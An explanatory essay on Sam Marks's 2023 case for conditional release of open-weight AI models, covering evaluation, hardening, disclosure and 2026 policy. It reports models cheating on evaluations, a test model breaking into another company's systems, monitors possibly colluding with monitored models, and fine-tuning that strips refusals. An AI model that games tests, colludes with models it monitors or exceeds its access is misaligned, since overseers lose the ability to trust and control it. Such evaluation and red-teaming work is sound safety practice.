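# Sam Marks on open-sourcing AI models and where a release threshold belongs

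## What Sam Marks argued in 2023

An AI developer can keep a model on its own computers and let people use it remotely, or publish the model for anyone to download. People in AI governance have long disagreed about whether developers should publish their most capable models. Publishing a model spreads both its benefits and its power to do harm, and it cannot be undone. On 3 November 2023, the researcher Sam Marks published a short essay on the question, *Thoughts on open source AI*, on the forum LessWrong. He thought Meta's free release of its language model LLaMA-2 had been good for the world, but he proposed that developers should publish more capable models only once society can withstand the harms they make possible.

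Marks finished a Harvard PhD on p-adic Hodge theory in May 2023 and then turned to machine learning as a postdoc at Northeastern University, according to his web page, *Samuel Marks*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now lists him among the researchers who mentor its fellows.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

When a developer publishes a model, it mainly publishes the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Whoever has them can run the model and alter it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's website, app or programming interface.

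Marks and most people in the debate say "open source" when "open-weight" would be more exact. In software, "open source" also means that the licence does not restrict who may use the code or for what. LLaMA-2 does not qualify because Meta's licence excludes commercial developers with more than 700 million monthly users. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) set licences aside, reasoning sensibly that licence terms will not stop someone planning serious harm.

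The developer of a closed model can filter requests, inspect the data that customers submit for fine-tuning (further training that changes what an existing model does), and correct a flaw for every user at once. It loses these controls when it releases the weights. Seger and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator whose safety filter users could remove by deleting a single line of code. Users can also fine-tune an open model to restore abilities that the developer had trained away, or to add new ones. The developer may issue a corrected version, but people who want the flaw have good reason to keep the old one. The files are also easy to share, since they are usually smaller than 256 gigabytes. Meta gave the weights of the first LLaMA only to researchers it had approved, and a week later they had leaked online.

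Publishing a model's weights has, in the same paper's words, no "undo" function. A developer who wrongly withholds a model can still publish it later, but one who wrongly publishes it can do very little to correct the mistake. Developers therefore have to apply a release threshold, meaning the condition beyond which they should not publish a model's weights, before they publish.

### The dispute in autumn 2023

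Seger and colleagues, a group of more than twenty researchers led from the Centre for the Governance of AI, did not object to the open release of models as strong as LLaMA-2, which had been free to download since July. They granted that openness had so far brought large net benefits and that current models were arguably not capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. They worried about models likely to arrive soon, which might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack critical infrastructure. They argued that publishing the code of ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers. They expected the reverse for highly capable models, because attackers can remove the safeguards, while fixes are slow to find and do not reliably reach copies already in circulation.

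They recommended that developers hold some such models back "at least initially". They added that these models might become safe to publish later, as society grew more resilient and safety mechanisms improved. The paper therefore allowed for the release threshold to change over time, though open-source advocates read it as a call for a ban.

1a3orn responded on 2 November with *Propaganda or Science*, which checked the paper's citations on biological risk against two tests. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* describes 1a3orn as an anonymous technology and science blogger. Under the "principle of substitution", a language model adds danger only if it supplies information that people cannot easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos. Under the "blocker principle", the lack of that information must also be a real obstacle to making a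 weapon. 1a3orn draws a comparison with atomic bombs, where the main obstacle is getting refined uranium, not learning the physics.

1a3orn thought none of the citations gave good evidence. The best were statements from Anthropic, based on data that outsiders could not see. Anthropic had called the effects "likely small today", though it thought the risk might become real within two to three years. 1a3orn accepted that such statements were some evidence about future models, but not enough to base a policy on. This criticism was about how well people had supported a claim in 2023, and it left open what later models would be able to do. Much of the dispute that followed came from readers who confused the two questions.

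According to LessWrong's index page *Open Source AI*, Marks posted his essay less than a day after 1a3orn's. Its tone is much milder, and it begins with unusually heavy caveats. Marks endorsed the post only about 50 per cent, below his normal bar for posting. He had thought about the subject for some 15 hours, did not consider himself an expert, and had not run the text by any experts. He was more confident that people ought to discuss the arguments than that the arguments were correct. His main reason for the half-endorsement was that he was not sure evaluators could foresee and measure every novel harm, meaning every harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. Anyone who cites the post in support of a policy should also mention that doubt.

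### Why a permanent ban is the wrong conclusion

Marks says that many people who worry about AI safety, but have not thought much about open-sourcing, think that open release of powerful systems seems dangerous and that governments should probably ban it. He considers this view naive if taken literally. He asks whether releasing the weights of GPT-5, which did not yet exist when he wrote, would still be a catastrophic risk in 2100 if people were colonising Mars with the help of a superintelligence that shared human aims. The example is extreme because it only has to show that the danger of releasing a given set of weights can change over time.

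Later in the post he reconstructs the reasoning behind the call for a ban. It goes roughly like this:

1. There is some level of capability, T, such that if everyone had access to a system beyond T, the result would be an existential threat in today's world.
2. On the current path, someone will one day release a system beyond T.
3. So open release is likely to lead to extinction, and governments should ban it.

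The problem with the words "in today's world" is that the world will have changed in many ways by the time anyone can release a system beyond T. In particular, Marks expects that there will probably be closed systems with capabilities far above T ("≫T"). He concludes that people in the safety community worry too much about threats from open models.

Let T-2023 be the level that would have been catastrophic in 2023, and T-2030 the level that would be catastrophic in 2030. If defences improve in between, T-2030 is higher, and a model that falls between the two levels would have been catastrophic in 2023 but would be tolerable in 2030. Proponents of a ban measure future models against T-2023, so their conclusion also depends on the premise that defences will not have improved enough to matter. They seldom state or defend that premise.

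This means that the conclusion does not follow, but it could still be true. Open models might improve faster than the world's defences, in which case an eventual release could still be catastrophic. Marks needs some reason to expect that defences can keep up, and he offers a thought experiment about lag.

Marks describes a hypothetical world in which the best open model always trails the best closed one by two years. He calls the closed one GPT-SoTA, for "state of the art". GPT-SoTA is used throughout the economy, including to detect and prevent certain kinds of attack. The best open model isn't capable enough to do significant harm without GPT-SoTA catching it. Marks concludes that open models would not be what kills people in this world, provided they can trust GPT-SoTA.

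Marks based the two-year gap on LLaMA-2, which he judged a little worse than GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model that by his count had come out 20 months earlier. In his scenario, the gap alone isn't enough to make open release safe. Closed models also have to be trustworthy and guarding the places where attacks would come, and catching an attack has to be feasible for a system two years ahead. That last condition is close to the point in dispute, and Marks assumes it. He calls the scenario an intuition pump, which is fair. It describes a coherent world in which open release is safe, which is enough to answer someone who thinks no such world could exist, but it doesn't estimate how likely that world is.

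Seger and colleagues had considered the same hope and were less optimistic. They wrote that AI models might one day guard against the misuse of other models, but that the technical means were underdeveloped and hard to deploy across a whole society. They also warned that models behind the frontier can still be dangerous and asked for caution with them too.

Marks says little about whether GPT-SoTA can be trusted. He assumes it is well-behaved because his subject is catastrophe caused by open models. If someone expects a misaligned closed model to cause a catastrophe first, he advises them to work on that problem instead. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it makes the safety of open release depend on closed models behaving well. Among his uncertainties, Marks lists that subtly misaligned models might coordinate with the models they are supposed to monitor.

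### What he said of LLaMA-2, and the threshold that follows

Marks thought that access to LLaMA-2 "probably" enabled no significant novel harms, and that Meta could therefore release it without anyone first putting new defences in place. As far as he could tell, the release had been good for the world, including for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

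In a footnote, Marks addresses the most awkward evidence against this. Someone had fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on virology data, and the resulting model gave hackathon participants useful instructions for obtaining and releasing the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. Marks does not dispute the result, but he notes that nobody knows how much worse the participants would have done with the internet alone, so the harm may not have been novel. This applies 1a3orn's principle of substitution to a single case. The defence is weaker than it may look, because without that comparison the harm may also have been novel, and the evidence would support little more than "probably".

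At the other extreme, Marks jokingly imagines a model that could discover how to turn rocks and air into a black hole. If no plausible defence exists, its developer would never be allowed to release it, and Marks hopes that even firm supporters of open source would agree.

Both verdicts come from one rule. A developer may publish a model once society has hardened itself against every serious novel harm that the model enables. Hardening, which Marks calls "robustify[ing]", means changing systems and institutions so that a given misuse no longer does serious damage. LLaMA-2 passes because it probably enables no such harms, while the black-hole model fails for as long as society has no defence against the one harm it enables. Most future models would fall somewhere between. For example, a model that can write expert phishing emails to thousands of targets may not be published until a reliable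 detector is widely available, but may be published afterwards, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Marks sketches a procedure for deciding such cases, modelled on the way security researchers disclose software flaws.

Marks names no benchmark score or amount of computing power beyond which release becomes wrong, and on his view any such number would go out of date as defences changed. The T in his post is part of the argument he is attacking, so summaries that credit him with a fixed capability cutoff are inaccurate.

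Marks recognizes that the threshold can also tighten over time. A model might be harmless in combination with every tool that exists on the day of its release, but dangerous in combination with a closed model that appears a few months later, when the weights are already public. A threshold that depends on the state of the world therefore has to account for conditions after the release, which are much harder to check than conditions on the day.

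### Hostility, and rules that wait for evidence

Marks's second reason for wanting the argument put more carefully was that opposition to open release was making enemies for the safety community. Open source has a long history in software, and its supporters have considerable influence in the technology industry. He feared that "AI safety vs. open source" would become a major battlefront that made consensus hard to reach, and a worse split than the one between people concerned about AI discrimination and people concerned about extinction. He had noticed that safety concerns gained little ground at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and guessed that its open-source culture was the reason.

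1a3orn's post *Propaganda or Science*, published the day before, supports what Marks said about the hostility of the debate, but not what he said about MIT. In it, 1a3orn accused Open Philanthropy, which had funded almost all the papers the post criticises, of "burning the epistemic commons". Marks put part of the blame on his own side. He thought the hostility was a real misfortune to the extent that it came from a needless fixation on open models or from sloppy arguments about them, and he expected more precise accounts of the dangers to reduce it.

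He favoured rules of the form "if there is evidence of danger, then restrict". One argument for such rules is that the evidence will probably come in time. If closed models reach each level of capability first, people will have seen a closed model of the same scale misbehave before an open one can do comparable damage. Another is that such a rule won't hinder development excessively if the fears prove groundless, because its restrictions will never take effect. A ban adopted in advance would hinder development just as much whether or not the danger was real. People who disagree about the future could therefore support the same rule, since each side would expect to be proved right.

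The first part again depends on open models lagging behind closed ones. If open models caught up, the first clear evidence of a danger might be damage done by a model that nobody can withdraw. Such a rule also doesn't protect against a danger that testers miss in the closed model.

Marks acknowledged that his rule might not favour openness in practice. He thought it reasonable to guess that within a few years the best models would be able to cause major catastrophes if released, and that even with AI assistance people could not fix the relevant weaknesses until after "the singularity", by which he means a point where humans no longer control events. In that case his proposal amounts to a ban on open models "with extra steps". If progress towards harmful abilities is slower, as many supporters of open source expect, it amounts to testing a model and then releasing it. He considered this a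 merit of the rule, because which policy it became would depend on the facts, and neither camp had to win the argument beforehand.

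## The release procedure and who would run it

Marks's rule depends on facts that someone has to establish. He took his procedure for establishing them from cryptography, at the suggestion of the computer scientist Boaz Barak.

A researcher who finds a flaw in a widely used encryption scheme can do harm by publishing the flaw at once, because less scrupulous people will exploit it. Keeping it secret is also dangerous, because nobody will fix it and an attacker may find it later. Under responsible disclosure, the researcher tells the affected parties, gives them a reasonable time to fix the flaw, and may then publish everything, including working code.

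Marks's example is Google's attack on SHA-1, a hash function, which reduces any file to a short fingerprint. Google found a way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. It announced the attack publicly because so many organisations relied on SHA-1. Google proved that the attack worked but withheld the details others needed to copy it immediately, and gave everyone 90 days to stop using SHA-1. The deadline made people hurry, and publishing the details later helped other researchers look for similar flaws.

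Marks concedes in a footnote to *Thoughts on open source AI* that biosecurity might be the better model for some of these dangers. People in that field discourage open talk about weaknesses, partly because biological weaknesses are so hard to fix. The biologist Kevin Esvelt told nobody, not even his adviser, about his idea for a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population, until he was sure that it favoured defence. If the same caution applies to AI, evaluators cannot simply announce what a model can do in biology the way Google announced its attack.

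### Four steps and an imaginary model

Marks imagines a company, Mesa, that wants to publish a model named camelidAI. The best closed model, GPT-SoTA, is well behaved and much more capable. Before Mesa may publish, four things have to happen:

1. Evaluators look for significant novel harms that camelidAI could cause if anyone could download it.
2. They disclose the harmful capabilities they find.
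3. Mesa works with the people who run the affected systems until those systems can withstand everyone having camelidAI.
4. Someone certifies that the hardening is complete, and Mesa publishes the weights.

In the first step, evaluators need at least every tool that later users will have. They must be able to fine-tune camelidAI, build other software around it and let it call GPT-SoTA. Marks suggests asking GPT-SoTA for a comprehensive list of ways an AI might seize power, then fine-tuning camelidAI to carry out the individual steps of those plans. Testing only the version that Mesa intends to publish would reveal little, since users can change it within hours.

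If the evaluators find that a fine-tuned camelidAI excels at mass phishing, Mesa has to delay the release until there is a reliable phishing detector, which Marks wants to be open source. If they also find that camelidAI can guide a layperson through making a dangerous pathogen, the companies and laboratories that supply biological materials need stronger safeguards first. Marks would close suppliers that do not screen their orders, or force them to screen with GPT-SoTA's help. He admits that a very capable model might require something as ambitious as making society robust to engineered pandemics. He thinks people should take these measures even if Mesa never releases anything, because a misaligned AI or an illegally released model could exploit the same weaknesses.

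Under this procedure, LLaMA-2 goes straight from evaluation to release, and the black-hole model never gets past the third step. Marks also considers what happens if open models overtake closed ones, so that GPT-SoTA is no longer much help. The procedure then becomes a ban on releasing models that can cause significant novel harms they can't also reliably prevent.

Marks likes the procedure because it makes the argument specific. If evaluators have shown that camelidAI can engineer a pathogen, Mesa can't dismiss the danger as hype, and people can discuss how to stop that particular harm. This advantage depends on the evaluators sharing enough of their evidence to convince a sceptic, and in biology they may have good reason to withhold it.

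### No deadline

Marks's procedure differs from the one used in cryptography in two ways. Mesa may not set a deadline, so if a defence takes ten years to build, Mesa waits ten years. Mesa also helps build the defence, whereas in cryptography the affected parties fix their own systems. Marks thinks this is fair to Mesa, because a company that knows its model could cause massive harm and has no plan for preventing it should not publish the model.

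Without the deadline, the affected parties have less reason to act. Google will publish a working attack against an email provider that ignores its warning for 90 days, but a provider that ignores Mesa's warning loses nothing by delaying. Marks acknowledges that the affected parties could in principle delay forever, and suggests that the government fine companies that give the work too little priority. That is a bigger proposal than it looks, because the authority that runs the procedure would then need powers over email providers and biological laboratories as well as AI developers.

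Marks considers the whole scheme close to what supporters of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) already want. An RSP is a developer's commitment to take set precautions once its models reach set capabilities. As he understands the idea, a developer has to make a "safety argument" before it trains or deploys a model, and he gives three kinds. The developer can argue that the model isn't capable of significant damage, that it could do damage but won't try (for instance, because outsiders can reach it only through a controlled interface), or that it might try but would fail because the developer runs it in a tightly controlled environment.

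Publishing the weights defeats the last two arguments in their usual form, because users can fine-tune away the model's reluctance and its environment becomes, in Marks's phrase, potentially "the entire world". For LLaMA-2, the developer could still rely on the model's lack of capability. For a stronger model, hardening is a way to restore the argument from a controlled environment by relying on the world's defences instead of the developer's. The strength of the world's defences is much harder to demonstrate, and a developer has far less control over it.

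### The blanks, and whether they make the rule a ban

Marks did not settle who would carry out any part of the procedure. He listed Mesa, the government or a third party as possible evaluators, with question marks, and left the recipient of the disclosure and the certifier blank. If Mesa published early, he would treat it as a bad actor, like a hacker who releases an attack without warning. He says Mesa should perhaps be liable for the harm camelidAI causes, but he is "not really sure".

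These gaps matter because the candidates have different interests. Mesa knows the model best and wants to publish it. An official who certifies a model takes the blame if something goes wrong and gets little credit if nothing does.

One commenter on the essay predicted that the rule would amount to an effective ban on general-purpose open models, even those far behind the frontier, and gave three reasons. First, once evaluators have to consider fine-tuning, added software and calls to the best closed models, the possible "novel harms" are unlimited, so nobody can show that there are none. The commenter doubted that even closed models would pass. Second, open-source developers are numerous and often small, so only a company like Meta could afford a proper evaluation. Third, nobody has an incentive to harden systems or certify models for release, so by default neither would happen.

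The procedure, as narrowed in a reply, applies only to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. The same reply included a suggestion that, in practice, the rule could cover any training run above some well-chosen amount of computing power. This answers the point about small developers fairly well, since someone who fine-tunes LLaMA-2 at home would fall below the cutoff. But evaluators of the original model would have more work, because they would have to foresee what all the exempt developers might make of it. The change also does not address the unbounded search or the missing incentives.

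Another commenter objected that paperwork and perhaps lawyers' fees would be a big barrier for small teams and would turn open-source advocates against the scheme. Someone replied by asking whether that wasn't the point. But Marks wanted harmless models to be released once someone had tested them, and a procedure that blocks them through its cost alone fails at that. The compute cutoff is a better reply to the objection, because anyone who can pay for a very large training run can also pay legal fees.

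Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, took up the idea in a Twitter thread in July 2024, crediting Marks, but changed the part that worried the first commenter. He was content for open models to stay a year or two behind. If they looked likely to catch up, he would require a disclosure period before a developer published a new model's weights, so that people could first build the model into their defences, perhaps by remote access. He wanted the period to have a fixed length, because otherwise red tape and special interests could delay the release.

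Ngo's version needs no certifier and restores the deadline for the affected parties, but the weights come out at the end of the period whether or not anyone is ready. Applied without exceptions, it would release the black-hole model after a short delay. Ngo presumably would not apply it that way, since he adds that almost everyone wants great care with models that can design new weapons of mass destruction. Marks's version has the opposite weakness, because it sets no deadline, but it could also lead to release before people are ready. One critic in the comments expected people to say that four years was surely enough for some biological defence, and then to press for release after four years even though the defence was not in place. A certifier would have to resist that pressure for as long as the work took.

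Another proposal, "regulated source", avoids public release. A regulator would set standards for AI uses and developers, and could require organisations that met them to share code and other knowledge with one another. The commenter who proposed it had in mind a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and hoped that sharing would reduce both the race between companies and the concentration of power. Critics replied that it would be too hard to enforce to satisfy people who want government intervention, and would offer nothing to people who want open access. They also pointed to the leak of the first LLaMA. The proposer thought that organisations could guard weights about as well as they guard important cryptographic keys, which is plausible for a few organisations but less so for many. The proposal addresses Marks's problem by giving up much of the benefit of open weights, since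 the small developers and academics who gain most from them are the least likely to be included.

### What OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss

The closest real-world equivalent to Marks's first step came in August 2025, when OpenAI published the weights of two models named gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before the release, the company tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could. OpenAI lists Barak, who had given Marks his analogy, among the release's contributors.

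The team imagined a skilled adversary who had millions of dollars' worth of computing time and could train the model further, but could not build one like it from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour the trainer wants. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. Then they trained one version to answer biology questions with a web browser, and another to solve 264 computer-security puzzles with a terminal and hacking tools.

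The biology version improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat o3, then a leading closed OpenAI model, by one point on a test of laboratory know-how but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The security training achieved very little. The original model had never refused security tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. No version could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

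OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached the company's "High" level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond the help they would otherwise have. This standard is very close to Marks's idea of a novel harm. It also shows that a company can name the harms in advance and ignore the rest, which limits a search that the first commenter thought was boundless. Wallace and colleagues didn't test everything Marks asked for. They didn't combine gpt-oss with other language models, which they list among the methods that might have produced higher scores.

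OpenAI also consulted three outside reviewers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that they marked as most urgent. One reviewer was METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR (2025) wrote that its recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days and that nobody asked it whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI told it that internal thresholds for "High" biological capability existed but did not share them. The evaluation therefore had some outside scrutiny, but OpenAI made the final judgement itself, using a standard that outsiders could not see.

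The comparison with other open models is harder to defend. OpenAI also tested whether gpt-oss would advance the biological capabilities of open models, at first comparing it mainly with DeepSeek's R1. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than R1. While OpenAI was still testing, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and found that gpt-oss was no longer a significant advance. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel called this approach a "moving target". They add that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

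Their criticism also applies to Marks's rule. If "novel" means beyond what people could already do, then every release makes the next one less novel. A careless developer who publishes first gives everyone else an excuse to release, even if society has not hardened itself in the meantime. Wallace and colleagues saw this danger and asked developers to consider absolute risk too, since a series of small advances could take open models to a high level of risk without any single release looking like a large step. Marks could repair his rule by having evaluators count a harm as novel until society has hardened itself against it, whichever model first made it possible. A developer could then no longer use a rival's release to justify its own, but it would have to wait even while the rival's model was already causing the harm.

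### Whom a national rule could bind

Marks's procedure depends on somebody having authority over Mesa. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) gives GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen as examples of the most capable open-weight models, and all four are Chinese.

The United States has not yet used its authority over its own developers. A June 2026 executive order lets the government access certain models in the 30 days before release. In August the White House showed companies a voluntary testing framework. It covered closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities and left out open-weight ones, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). On 13 August PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) carried a report that officials were preparing to include open-weight models. The White House had still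 not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check these reports.

The exemption is odd if one cares about irreversible releases. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the next version's weights, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less rigorously.

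MacCarthy also thinks that a US ban on models that fail their tests would be more effective than critics say. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law applies to all of these. It doesn't apply to servers and users abroad, so MacCarthy relies on cooperation with China for those. The argument seems right for ordinary companies, which would stop using a banned model, but weaker for a capable attacker, who needs only one copy.

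The law may not allow even that. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. After the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, the administration reportedly considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. One complaint was that Chinese developers had trained their models on the outputs of American ones. By mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the list over that complaint, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

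Closed models are far easier to control than open-weight ones. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) describes a Commerce Department directive of 12 June that required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers. A similar directive could not shut off Kimi K3, an open-weight model.

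A US rule on release would therefore bind mainly American developers, and an article in Just Security warns that shutting down their open-weight work would probably just send users to Chinese models. That is a good argument against a ban on American releases alone, but a weaker one against Marks's procedure, which would still let American developers publish harmless models, provided that the evaluations were quick and cheap.

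China's government is the one that could make Moonshot wait. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers from its inaction that it did not find the risk of Kimi K3 or its predecessors unacceptable. Beijing's view may change. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to protect national security and keep control of the technology. Such a limit might keep weights private without anyone hardening anything.

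Other governments can evaluate a Chinese model and strengthen their defences against it without Beijing's help, but they cannot decide when its developer publishes. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, giving defenders 11 days' notice. Google gave 90 days' notice to users of SHA-1. Eleven days would be enough only for defenders who had already learned from a closed model what to expect.

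## Whether defences can be ready before release

Marks's procedure could fail even if every government enforced it. Evaluators might miss a harm, or find one that nobody can defend against. Open models might follow closed ones so quickly that defenders get little warning, and proof of a danger might come only after the weights are public. Commenters raised versions of these worries in 2023, and the models of 2026 provide some evidence on each.

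### What evaluators can foresee

Marks feared that evaluators would be outnumbered and no better equipped than the public. GPT-SoTA would help the evaluators search for harms, but after the release it would also help the millions of people who had downloaded camelidAI.

A commenter on *Thoughts on open source AI* added that camelidAI could improve after its release, as people found better ways to fine-tune it, assemble training data or build software around it. The commenter thought such advances might be enough for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to make a lot of money from online crime, and found it hard to be more than 99 per cent confident that there would be no sudden jump in capabilities. The commenter suggested that people should perhaps just accept the "maybe 1-5%" of cases where a jump happened, since it probably wouldn't threaten human existence and there were probably larger dangers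 elsewhere.

Someone replied that developers had by then seen enough of these techniques to estimate roughly how much more they could add. Evaluators could therefore leave a safety margin, though it might not cover a technique unlike any earlier one.

The Chinese company Z.ai has since provided a good test of this exchange. It published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On 8 July the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished assessing the model and judged its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Five weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, made without building a new base model, which could sometimes complete a kind of attack that GLM-5.2 had always failed to complete. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training a developer gives a model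 after its initial training on a vast body of data. In part of this training, the model practised security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

This supports the commenter who feared jumps. Anyone with a copy of GLM-5.2 could have attempted similar training, although few people have Z.ai's computing power or experience. A safety margin would have covered the jump only if the evaluators had allowed for an adversary with the resources of a large AI company. Past experience isn't a very reliable guide to the right margin. When OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra security training in 2025, the model gained almost nothing.

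Official evaluators don't always try as hard as Marks wanted. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. Tests can also overestimate a model's skills if the evaluator doesn't notice that it cheated. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out attacks with several stages, but that in separate evaluations the model broke its instructions and cheated to reach correct answers.

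Evaluators can therefore show that a model is dangerous much more convincingly than that it is safe. If they fail to make it do harm, they have learned only that their budget and methods were not enough, so Marks's certifier would need to know how hard they tried.

### Harms that are easier to cause than to prevent

One commenter doubted that society could always harden itself against the harms evaluators found, and gave the example of a chatbot that people fall in love with. Building one is probably much easier than building a technology that stops people falling in love with chatbots. A therapy bot could help people who were already hopelessly attached, but only after the harm had happened. Defence might be easier in software, since an AI that can reliably break into a program might also be able to rewrite it and prove mathematically that the new version is secure. But a few harms that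 are easier to cause than to prevent would make the plan infeasible, and the commenter expected more of them as models became more general.

This objection is a bigger problem for Marks's hope of eventual release than for safety, because under his rule the weights stay private if no defence exists. But the chatbot example shows a gap in the rule, which covers "significant" novel harms without defining "significant". If unhappy attachments to chatbots count, a single harm without a remedy could block the release of models that are useful in every other way.

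Another critic thought Marks assumed there were easy ways to harden the world. The only proper defence against biological weapons might be to monitor the entire internet, which people may not want, and a developer eager to publish would then be tempted to offer a sham plan. The critic also objected to the scenario in which open models always trail by two years. Defenders would have two years to prepare for a bioweapon capability, whether or not that was realistic, and would face the same deadline for every other dangerous capability.

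That is a fair criticism of the scenario, in which only the lag delays release, but it doesn't apply to the procedure, where Mesa waits as long as the work takes. The critic also argued that a plan whose key assumption has a 50 per cent chance of holding often has almost no value, rather than half its full value. This seems too harsh on a rule that lets the certifier refuse when in doubt, but it is right about a certifier who approves a release based on a plan that has only an even chance of working.

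Biology is the worst case. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that capable models might quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials. He presented this as a worry that rigorous testing should settle, not as an established fact. He wrote that defending against such weapons would take several years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. The screening of orders that Marks proposed is far quicker than developing and distributing a vaccine, but it will stop much less if widely available materials are enough to make a weapon.

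Computer security is more hopeful, but there too the defence has several steps. Trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave them before its rivals had a similar model. Somebody then has to write each fix and get it to users. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, showed that attackers could exploit the delay between those two steps, according to its *Open-weight models*. The makers of the Firefox browser had published security fixes that users had not yet received. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Because the published fixes had revealed the flaws, users were not protected until they received the update.

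### How much warning closed models give

Defenders can start early if a dangerous ability appears in a closed model first. AISI calls the time before open models catch up "preparation time". In 2023, Marks estimated this gap at 20 months, counting up to the day he was writing. LLaMA-2 had come out that July, about 16 months behind GPT-3.5 on his figures.

Marks was probably generous in judging LLaMA-2 only a little worse than GPT-3.5. SemiAnalysis later compared LLaMA-2 with GPT-3.5 Turbo by averaging their scores on four tests, with the best result of the period on each test set to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and LLaMA-2 averaged 39.9. Turbo was newer than the version Marks had dated, so the comparison doesn't refute him, but it suggests that the actual lag in 2023 was at least as long as he thought.

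The lag between closed and open models is much shorter now. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures it by finding when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as a given open model on a general capability index. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. A month before, when Kimi's weights came out, the lag was 64 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The true lag would be longer if companies had private models with the same scores earlier, which they may have. Epoch AI, using its own general index, found an average lag of four months from January to May.

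These general figures are a poor guide to any particular danger. In July, AISI measured the lag in cyber capabilities alone, using two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind. The simulated networks also lacked active defenders.

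In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities. The gap may not have widened since July, because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests. Closed models had also improved sharply in April with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI had warned that its figure did not predict whether open models would make the same jump.

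How far open models lag behind closed ones varies widely with the ability and the test. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release by Raschka's general measure, but The Decoder reported that British and American government testers found it far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. By contrast, CAISI matched GLM-5.2's overall ability to a closed model six months older and its cyber ability to one only four months older. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months where the test questions were public and eight to ten where they were private. A certifier would need to measure the lag for the harm in question, preferably with tests that developers have not seen.

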